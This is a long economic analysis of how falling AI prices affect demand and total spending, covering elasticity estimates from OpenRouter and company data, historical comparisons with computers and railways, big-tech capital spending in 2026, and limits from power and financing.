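The researchers then simulated a day of traffic in which each of 80 million questions went either to one of four small models on an Apple M4 Max, a chip for high-end personal computers, or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut the cost by 59% compared with sending every question to the large model. A perfect router cut it by 74%, and one that was right 60% of the time cut it by 45%.

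The simulation assumes that the large model answers whenever the router chooses wrongly, so quality never suffers. A real router that sends a hard question to a small model may return a wrong answer that nobody notices. The simulated savings are also reductions in the system's total cost, which a company that runs a router could keep instead of lowering its prices.

How a buyer uses a saving depends on how they value capability. Someone who only needs good-enough answers spends less. Under the fixed-sum rule, the buyer spends the same total but uses the saving on harder questions, where the extra compute makes a difference.

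Many small models are free to download, so someone who runs one at home pays for electricity and the computer but not the developer. The best single model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, fits on an M4 Max machine with 128 GB of memory, far more than most people have. Smaller models need less memory but answered fewer of the questions, with Qwen3-4B answering about half and Qwen3-14B about 60%.

Downloadable models also trail the best paid models by a wide margin on harder work. On the October index from Artificial Analysis, the best downloadable models scored 32, against 36 for Haiku 5.5 and 58 for Opus 5.5. One of them, GLM-5.3, is too large for an ordinary computer. A free model at home suits tasks that only need to meet a fixed standard, and it can handle more of them as small models improve.

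### Splitting the cost of training

A model's users share the cost of training it. If a training run costs $1 billion and 10 million people use the model, each person's share is $100. With 100 million users, it is $10. But someone who has the model reason at length about their tax return can't share the cost of that reasoning with other users.

This makes the best training budget far larger than any single user could justify. Suppose 10 million people each value a point at $33 a year, the figure implied by a Plus subscription, and a doubling of training compute adds 5 points. A doubling is then worth about $166 a year to each user and $1.66 billion a year to the group. The fixed-sum formula applied to the whole group gives a best training budget of about $2.4 billion a year, or $240 per user. With 100 million such users, the best budget is $24 billion a year.

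This arithmetic overstates what a developer can afford. It holds only if the better model costs no more to run and the developer collects every dollar of value that the extra training creates, even though rivals sell similar models and users can switch. A replacement may also come out within months, so the developer has little time to earn the money back.

Sharing also limits what a rich buyer can get. Someone willing to pay $100,000 a year for an assistant can't commission a better model, since a private training run would cost thousands of times as much. They can only buy more inference from a model trained for everyone, which adds little capability at the top of the range. Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the ten best models on the October index, costs $13.04 a task and scores lower than Opus 5.5. The extra money can still pay for many copies working on separate tasks.

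## Does cheaper AI raise or lower total spending on it?

When AI gets cheaper, a business that only needs its emails sorted spends less, while one that can always use a better answer may spend more. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers shift towards something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. Falling prices raise AI's share of all spending if its elasticity is above 1 and lower it if the elasticity is below 1. Most direct estimates for AI are slightly above 1, but they come from a small part of the market and largely reflect customers switching between sellers.

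### From prices to shares

If the elasticity is *s*, the amount of AI that people buy, relative to other things, grows as its relative price falls, in proportion to the price raised to the power −*s*. Spending is price times quantity, so

*AI spending / all other spending ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − s)*

Suppose AI starts at 1% of total spending and its price falls tenfold. If the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 32 times as much AI relative to other things, at a tenth of the price. The ratio of AI spending to other spending therefore rises by a factor of 3.2, and AI's share reaches about 3.1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 3.2 times as much, and the share falls to about 0.3%.

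| Elasticity | Growth in relative use after a tenfold price fall | Share after a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall | After a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10× | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 12.6× | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 31.6× | 3.1% | 9.2% | 24% |

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has been falling 13-fold a year. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would reach the last column in less than three years. The price of useful work may fall more slowly. Either way, the difference between 1.1 and 1.5 matters far more to a forecast than it first appears.

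Studies of particular markets usually report a related number, the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The two numbers are almost equal for a product that takes 1% of spending. A buyer who needs only a fixed level of capability has an elasticity of 0. A buyer who gains a fixed sum from each point of capability spends the same total at any price, which is an elasticity of 1.

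### Coal, water and cars

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, recounts that the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and therefore more widely used. When greater efficiency increases total use of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox or Jevons effect.

If a car goes twice as far on a litre of fuel, each kilometre takes half as much fuel. If its owner then drives 20% further, the car burns 40% less fuel. It burns more only if the owner drives more than twice as far. The Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency raises total fuel use, therefore requires the demand for driving to have an elasticity above 1.

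Epoch AI gives an example of each outcome. Greater efficiency has often raised total consumption in water markets, while better fuel economy in cars has tended to cut costs without raising total fuel use. Driving takes time as well as fuel, which limits how much further people want to go when fuel economy improves. Epoch adds that most studies of modern energy markets find some extra demand, but too little to cancel the savings.

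For AI, the resource is compute, and the effect of a price fall depends on its cause. If better methods halve the compute needed for a task and the price of compute stays the same, compute use and spending rise or fall together. If chips get cheaper, use can rise while spending falls. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would lead customers to use about three times as much and spend about 70% less on it, so a chip maker could sell far more computing power and still lose revenue.

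### Epoch AI's case for higher spending

The Jevons effect became a popular argument in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Some commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied by citing Jevons. Epoch AI agreed that spending would probably rise but thought the Jevons analogy was a poor reason to expect this, because greater efficiency does not necessarily increase consumption.

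Epoch instead looks at AI's own history. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the first stage of training has fallen by about a factor of three each year, yet spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold. Epoch gives two reasons. Better methods make large training runs more attractive because developers expect more capable models from them. Cheaper AI also lets customers afford more and better services, and they spend more in total if AI can easily replace other inputs, such as human labour.

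Epoch distinguishes methods that help the largest models from those that mostly help others catch up. DeepSeek's changes to its model's structure should improve performance even at unprecedented scales. Distillation mainly widens access to capability that already exists, so it gives developers less reason to enlarge their biggest runs.

Spending on AI rose as methods became more efficient, so better methods don't always reduce spending. But this doesn't measure elasticity, because models also became able to do new things, and developers might have spent more for that reason alone. Much of the money also came from investors betting on future sales, so the rise in spending is weak evidence of how customers respond to price.

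Epoch's first reason is also weaker if returns to compute are logarithmic, because better methods then don't change the gain from the next doubling. In that case, the best training budget rises only if extra points of capability become more valuable as models improve.

Epoch expects total spending to rise because it expects AI to automate a large share of human work. It acknowledges that if progress stalled at roughly the level of today's chatbots, nearly everyone would eventually have a good enough one, and further cost reductions would lower total spending. Its strongest argument is therefore a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which past growth in spending can't confirm.

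### What happened to computers

Computers are the closest precedent, and their history supports both sides. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion after inflation, according to work by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that Epoch AI cites. Computers' share of American output rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash. Epoch puts spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of output.

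Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen about 30% a year since 2000. At that rate, the formula implies an elasticity of about 0.94 over 25 years. This is a rough calculation that treats price as the only influence, but on this estimate an elasticity slightly below 1 was enough for computing to lose two-fifths of its share. Epoch suggests that consumer markets became saturated, since a person with one good smartphone gets little from a second.

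The pattern looks different for information processing equipment, a broader category than computers. In 2000, its share was about 2.0% and its relative price was falling by about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share should have reached 2.6% a decade later, and Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that it almost exactly did.

He also gives the average changes in price and share for six technology sectors, including the four below. The last column comes from putting his figures into the share formula.

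| Sector | Average change in relative price | Average change in share | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Internet services | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

The formula can mislead badly when something other than price is changing, as the extremes show. Households bought internet services because they had just become available, so 5.6 mostly measures the arrival of a new product. The figure for photography is negative probably because phones replaced cameras, not because lower prices led people to buy fewer of them. AI is spreading like the internet did, so applying the same formula to its early years would probably give too high an estimate as well.

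The mix of computing that people paid for also shifted towards software. In Nordhaus's figures for American private capital (the stock of buildings, machines and intellectual property), the share made up of computers fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, while software's share rose from 0.7% to 1.6%. Some of the money saved on hardware may have gone to programmers. An AI company could likewise pay less for chips while its customers pay more for the services built on them.

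Nordhaus asked whether information technology was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, a point some computer scientists call the Singularity. He argued that this depends on how easily information can substitute for everything else. Growth speeds up, perhaps enormously, if the substitution is easy. Otherwise, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering, because the economy "does not run on bits alone" and people still need physical goods such as food.

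He devised seven tests and applied them to American data. Five were negative. For example, neither productivity growth nor wages had accelerated. The two positive tests were a rising share of income going to owners of capital and a rising share of information technology within that capital. In his simulations, growth became explosive when capital's share of income reached 80%. Extending the first trend put that point at about 2100, give or take 20 years. Extending the second put explosive growth more than a century away.

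He concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data end by 2014, well before chatbots, so they describe computers that mostly did what people programmed them to do. He also warned that he couldn't explain why capital's share was rising, so the date of 2100 is little more than an illustration.

### Customers on a model marketplace

More direct evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses its public data to estimate how demand for tokens responds to price. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so a simple comparison would understate how much high prices reduce demand. The paper therefore looks at open models, because several companies sell the same one at different prices, which holds quality nearly constant.

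The price elasticity estimates use 32,539 daily observations and control for each seller's speed, delay and limit on text length. Without controlling for model quality, the elasticity was 0.55. Comparing sellers of the same model raised it to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's daily ups and downs gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The plausible range is therefore about 0.7 to 1.5, so a price cut could either lower or raise total spending.

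Demirer and colleagues interpret the elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run, even though it is above 1. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers of the same model and add nothing to the total, so the elasticity for the whole market must be substantially lower. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response isn't a human decision. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi also estimated an elasticity of almost exactly 1 from OpenRouter data and found that price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

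Over longer periods, the same data point towards higher spending. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly flat in 2025, at close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The number of tokens they used grew enormously, so spending must have grown about as fast as use. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, but customers responded by choosing better models. The median intelligence score of the tokens they bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year. A 2026 journal version of the study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

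Not every customer upgrades to newer models. In late 2025, programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32 and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens, apparently because an older model was good enough. New models also vary in how much demand they add. Fradkin (2025) had found in *Demand for LLMs* that some mainly attract new users and others mainly take business from rivals. In the larger study, Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly replaced older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an immediate loss to other models.

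### A price cut in July 2026

A large discount gives a cleaner test because the price changes suddenly. OpenRouter sold two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI also permanently cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, another model in the family that stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold.

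At the full discounts, customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. These estimates probably overstate the effect of price, because OpenAI had launched both models on 9 July, and use of a new model normally grows for a while.

Usage data from the days after the promotion supports that suspicion. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, but their combined daily use was 38% higher. Only about a third of the customers who had tried them kept using them, so a small number of heavy users must account for much of the increase. OpenRouter had only six days of data for this period, but something other than a lower price must have caused the growth.

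OpenRouter says that about three-quarters of the two models' gain came from other companies. That figure describes shares of all tokens, so one model can gain share only if others lose it. Most rivals sold more tokens during the promotion than before. Many of the discounted tokens may therefore have been extra use, though rivals might have grown faster without the discount.

OpenRouter also handles only a small share of AI use. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate its share at just under 1% of the market for running language models, and *AI Premium*, a study of AI use and share prices, estimates it at about 2% of tokens. Its customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond to price more than a company with a single supplier does.

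### Company budgets

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that American businesses using Ramp, a corporate spending platform, paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in September, a 41% drop. They would have had to buy 1.7 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. In August, the top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%.

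Part of the fall in price came from customers choosing cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and some companies now steer employees away from them by default. OpenRouter's customers did the opposite in 2025. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that mid-priced models had become good enough to limit what companies would pay for the best. One month of cuts by heavy users doesn't establish a trend, but it is consistent with an elasticity below 1.

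An Atlanta Fed (2026) survey of a much wider range of firms found that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. If falling prices caused the whole increase, and prices fell 13-fold in that time, the elasticity would be about 1.2. If prices fell by only 40%, as in Zhu's index of list prices, it would be about 1.8. Neither figure is a good estimate, because many firms were just starting to use AI and their budgets cover more than tokens. But the gap between them shows that nobody can measure the elasticity well without knowing how fast prices are falling.

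### Spending moves to what stays scarce

AI can become far more widely used while its share of spending shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold fall in the price of AI increases its use tenfold relative to other things, but cuts its share of spending from 1% to 0.1%. The money that buyers save goes to things that haven't become cheaper.

A barber takes about as long over a haircut as barbers did 50 years ago. But barbers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or barbers would take other jobs, so the price of a haircut rises as other industries become more productive. If people keep buying haircuts anyway, services like these take a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it.

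Nordhaus compared changes in relative prices with changes in spending across up to 90 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2013. Over the longest period, when a category's price fell 10% relative to the others, spending on it fell about 4% relative to the others, which implies an elasticity of about 0.56. Pooling four shorter periods gives 0.81. The estimate for 1990 to 2013 is 1.17, although that result could easily be due to chance.

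Products have thus tended to lose share of consumer spending as they get cheaper, with some sign of the reverse only in the most recent period. For a set of industries with reliable data, Nordhaus estimated that shifting shares reduced yearly growth in consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points, mostly because of petrol. Without petrol, the estimated reduction was 0.015 percentage points.

Whether AI follows this pattern depends on what remains scarce. While people still have to check the work, meet the client or carry the boxes, cheaper AI makes those tasks a larger share of the cost. Cunningham, an economist who has worked on AI, argues in his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* that such bottlenecks exist only while AI can't do every task a person can. If it could, it would add to the supply of labour, and tasks that only people can do would no longer limit production. Some customers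 might still pay extra for a human teacher or therapist, but he points out that for 200 years people have replaced local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings.

Even when AI replaces people, spending on AI may not match what they earned. A firm that pays $100,000 a year for translation and switches to an AI at a hundredth of the price spends $1,000 for the same amount of work. To spend as much as before, it would have to find 100 times as much text worth translating. Whatever it saves goes to lower prices, higher profits or other purchases, which may include AI for work that nobody could afford before.

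## How much of world output goes to AI, and how far could that rise?

The four companies that build the most data centres, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world output of about $125 trillion this year, so the four are investing about 0.6% of it, mostly in AI. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 19% in five years. It will almost certainly stop doubling before then, and compute will grow more slowly once it does.

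### What companies spend and earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' forecasts of their own capital spending for 2026. The total rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped slightly in October. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, and gets a total of up to $828 billion.

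These totals are only a rough measure of AI spending. They include some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out Chinese companies and Oracle. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

The companies that make the leading models earn much less than this. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 (Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). By the end of October, its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached about $81 billion (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*). OpenAI has filed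 confidentially to go public and has not published comparable accounts.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%, so they came to about $18.8 billion. The first half accounted for $8.95 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $39 billion.

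| Measure | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2026, four companies | $720–740 billion | 0.6% |
| Capital spending in 2026, with SpaceX | up to $828 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at the pace of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's compute, at the pace of the third quarter | $39 billion | 0.03% |

If OpenAI's revenue is about the same as Anthropic's, their combined revenue is about 0.13% of world output, less than a quarter of what the four large companies are investing.

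### The same dollar, several times

Adding these rows together, along with the sales of chip makers such as Nvidia, would count many dollars more than once. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 to use its models. Anthropic's compute bill was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so about $55 goes to companies that provide computing power. If they spend $30 of it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia pays $10 to TSMC, which manufactures them, the four sellers report $195 in revenue although the bank spent only $100. National accounts avoid this by counting the value each company adds, which here is $45, $25, $20 and $10, or $100 in total.

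Adding this year's capital spending to this year's rental income also counts some equipment twice. A cloud company's chip purchases count as investment in the year it makes them, and Anthropic then pays for the same chips gradually through its rental fees.

Suppliers can also fund their own sales by investing in the AI companies that buy from them. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all suppliers to Anthropic, invested $26 billion in it just before its listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Anthropic spends that money on their chips and data centres, it returns to them as revenue, even though none of it came from Anthropic's customers.

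### An AI economy on an island

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, deal with double counting by imagining that all American AI activity takes place on an island, which imports chips, electricity and labour and exports AI services. Training a model counts as investment because the model keeps producing after training ends. They estimate that in 2025 the island produced $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, and used $23 billion of power and labour. The remaining $251 billion is about 0.8% of American output, or 0.2% of world output.

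One estimate of how much compute Americans used starts with data centres' electricity consumption. It converts the electricity into hours of work for each type of chip, using the chip's power draw, then multiplies the hours by the chip's rental price. By this method, spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or more than 140% each year. The amount of computation rose faster, by more than 210% a year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

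They then adjusted for quality. On OpenRouter, the lowest price per token at a given level of ability fell about 97% a year. Answers also grew 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a whole answer fell about 94%, or 16-fold. Since spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold, quality-adjusted inference output rose about 39-fold. For training, they used an older estimate that better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. Combining inference and training, they estimated that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

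The 140% growth rate is the relevant one for AI's share of the economy, because that share depends on what people pay. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to computer chips, whose quality improved enormously for decades while their share of American output stayed small and fairly stable, because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price. By their figures, the island's 2025 output would be worth $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the entire American economy produces, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

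The quality adjustment is also much less certain than the spending figure. If prices for equal capability fell only 40% a year, as Zhu found for list prices, inference output would have grown about fourfold instead of 39-fold. The spending figure is also uncertain, because the economists held rental prices constant for each type of chip and assumed that companies split compute equally between training and inference. There is hardly any data on the real split.

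### Railways and telephone networks

Economic historians estimate that British railway building took about 7% of national output at its peak in 1847, during a boom in railway shares. American telecoms companies invested a little over 1% of American output at their peak in 2000. The four large technology companies are now spending the equivalent of about 2.3% of American output, though they build some of their data centres abroad.

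The comparison with railways makes AI investment look more durable than it is. A railway embankment can last more than a century, but a chip loses its value quickly as better ones arrive. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much performance every year, a chip bought five years ago delivers less than a fifth as much performance per dollar spent as a new one. A company that stops investing in chips therefore soon falls behind.

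A share of one country's output also differs from a share of the world's, because a country can import steel and borrow foreign savings to pay for a boom. The world as a whole has to find the money and materials by making less of something else.

### How long could the share keep growing?

Capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was twice as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). If spending started at 0.6% of world output and doubled every year, it would reach 19.2% after five years. Only about a quarter of world output goes to investment of any kind, including houses, roads and factories, so AI would then take about three-quarters of all investment. After three more doublings, AI spending would exceed total world output.

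Slower growth in spending postpones the problem by years. The four companies are spending roughly three times as much as two years ago, so their spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. That is about 1.6-fold a year relative to an economy growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If that forecast covers the same companies, their spending would grow about 1.3-fold relative to the economy. The table extends each rate forward.

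| Growth of the share each year | Where the rate comes from | Share after 5 years | Years until it reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Banks' forecasts for 2027 | 2.2% | 13 |
| 1.6-fold | Average of the past two years | 6.3% | 7.5 |
| 2-fold | First nine months of 2026 | 19.2% | 5 |

In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said it was plausible that yearly spending on chips, chip factories and related infrastructure would reach trillions of dollars by about 2030. Spending $3 trillion a year would be about 2% of world output by then, which fits the top row better than the bottom row.

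Eventually customers have to pay for the equipment. Wages make up roughly half of world income, and much of what businesses could spend on AI is money they now spend on people. If companies invested 19% of world output in AI each year, customers would have to spend at least that much on AI services for the investment to be worthwhile. That is more than a third of all wages. Since AI would have to cost less than the people it replaced, it would need to take over a much larger share of paid work than that.

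### Models in which the share rises a long way

Epoch AI's 2025 simulation, GATE, links spending on AI to economic growth. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger fraction of the tasks people do, which increases output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Under the default settings, investing far more than companies do today is worthwhile because the eventual gain from automating most work is very large.

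The result depends on the assumption that some attainable amount of effective compute is enough to automate every useful task. Nobody knows that amount, or whether compute alone would be enough, so the user has to choose a number. The basic version also assumes that investors know how the investment will turn out. An actual investor might lose everything if full automation took 20 years longer than expected, or if competition passed all the gains to customers.

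Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where the economy ends up rather than how fast it gets there. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, including physical work by controlling machines, and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, he shows that AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, and that the share of income going to compute approaches 100%.

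Under these assumptions, an employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, while the income from compute keeps growing. Labour's share of output can't exceed

*human compute / (AI compute + human compute)*

where human compute is the amount it would take to do everyone's work with AI. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 8 billion people come to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for American AI chips in 2025 is equivalent to 10.7 million of Nvidia's H100, or very roughly 10²² operations a second. AI compute would have to grow between 800-fold and 800,000-fold to match human compute, at which point labour would get at most half of all income. At the recent growth rate of about threefold a year, that would take 6 to 12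 years. At half a doubling a year, a likely pace once spending stops outgrowing the economy, it would take roughly 20 to 40. Both calculations assume that AI can already do all the work as efficiently as a brain, which it can't.

In Restrepo's model, total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always go on producing as they did without it. That argument fails if AI and people compete for another scarce resource, such as land or energy. The same scarcity would undermine his conclusion about compute's share. If energy limited growth, the owners of power stations and fuel would collect much of the income, and extra chips would be worth little without electricity to run them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. That may be true, but his model takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't explain where the chips and power come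 from.

### Models in which bottlenecks hold it down

The share behaves very differently if people have to do even a small part of the work. In Benjamin Jones's simplified model, ρ is again the share of tasks that people do, and AI does the rest at 1/λ of a person's cost. Every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, so AI's share of the total cost is

*AI's share = ((1 − ρ) / λ) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)*

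The table shows AI's share of total cost for different values.

| Tasks that people still do | AI 10 times cheaper than people | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every row but the last, the Baumol effect shrinks AI's share of output as AI gets cheaper. The share rises only while AI takes on new tasks faster than it gets cheaper. If people still do 10% of tasks and AI becomes 100 times cheaper, AI does 90% of the tasks but accounts for about a twelfth of spending.

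Restrepo's conclusion corresponds to the bottom row, which differs from the row above it by only 1% of tasks. The bottleneck models assume that this last 1% is both impossible to automate and impossible to do without. The second assumption is easier to challenge. Restrepo classes much human work, such as hospitality, the arts and design, as valuable but not essential to growth. If buyers can substitute something AI makes for the tasks people do, AI's share falls much less than the table shows. The tasks he classes as essential, such as running the power supply or keeping order, are harder to replace, and it isn't known whether AI will ever do all of them.

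### When spending can no longer outgrow the economy

A company's compute grows because it spends more and because each dollar buys more. If spending doubles in a year and better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, the company can buy 2.8 times as much compute, or about 1.5 doublings. Once AI's share of output stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy, or about 3% a year after inflation. The compute that a year's spending can buy then grows 1.44-fold (1.4 × 1.03), or about half a doubling.

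Growth in training compute will probably slow before that. In the Epoch podcast, Edelman and Sevilla expected the growth of the largest training runs to fall from about fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold, because developers had little reason to make the runs longer. A run that starts later uses better chips and methods, and a developer that trains for a year has to wait that long before it can turn the model into a product. But developers have some room to use more chips at once. Edelman estimated that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its data centre held between 100,000 and 200,000.

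If each doubling of compute adds the same gain, these slower rates mean slower progress. Within Meta's families of models, a doubling of training compute adds about 2.8 points on Epoch AI's index, and better methods have added about 7 points a year. The table shows the yearly gain at each stage, first if methods keep improving at the same rate, and then if their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth, as it could because researchers need compute for their experiments.

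| Growth of training compute | Doublings a year | Points from compute | Total if methods keep their pace | Total if methods slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold a year, as since 2010 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 2.8-fold, once runs stop getting longer | 1.5 | 4.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 1.44-fold, once spending only keeps up with the economy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Yearly progress in the last row is between a quarter and two-thirds of what it has been. To make up the difference, better methods would have to add about 11.5 points a year instead of 7. METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly by using AI in its research, which suggests this is possible. But Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute almost stopped growing.

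The ceiling on AI's share of world output has a fairly small effect on capability. Raising the share from 0.6% to 5% would allow about 3 doublings of compute, adding 8 or 9 points. Raising it to 20% would allow 5 doublings, adding 14 points, which is one year's progress at the recent pace. Spending all of world output on AI would allow just over 7 doublings, adding about 20 points. These are all one-off gains, and the estimates depend on the slope measured on Meta's models still holding for runs hundreds of times larger.

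### Power, parts and borrowing

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American data centres used $12 billion of power for AI in 2025, about 5% of the $219 billion cost of the compute. Operators can therefore pay several times the normal price of electricity without raising their total costs much. The difficulty is building power stations and grid connections in time. Industry executives often put the cost of a data centre at around $50 billion per gigawatt of power. At that price, $740 billion buys about 15 gigawatts. Spending 32 times as much would require adding about 470 gigawatts in a single year, more than a tenth of the world's average electricity use. Local opposition could slow construction further, and The Korea Times suggests that AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres make large gains in the American midterm elections.

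There are already signs of shortages. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded what its compute can supply. Earlier in 2026, Meta raised its forecast partly because it expected to pay more for components as chip and memory prices climbed. Some of the growth in AI's share of output therefore reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

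Money may run short sooner than power. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies that doubled their capital spending invested $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their operations generated. This had not happened since 2011. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, so they can save little more there.

The cash their businesses generate grew 29% in a year. If it keeps growing at that rate and capital spending keeps doubling, they will have to raise about $550 billion from outside in 2027 and $1.8 trillion in 2028, even if they pay shareholders nothing. Nobody has ever raised trillions of dollars a year for one industry, but lenders and investors have been willing to fund these companies so far. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili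 record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to about $3.2 trillion of future spending, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. That includes $1.3 trillion for leases that haven't started yet. Some of Meta's leases run for as long as 30 years, and some of the total isn't for data centres. These commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but would make one more painful if it happened.

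### Is spending ahead of the returns?

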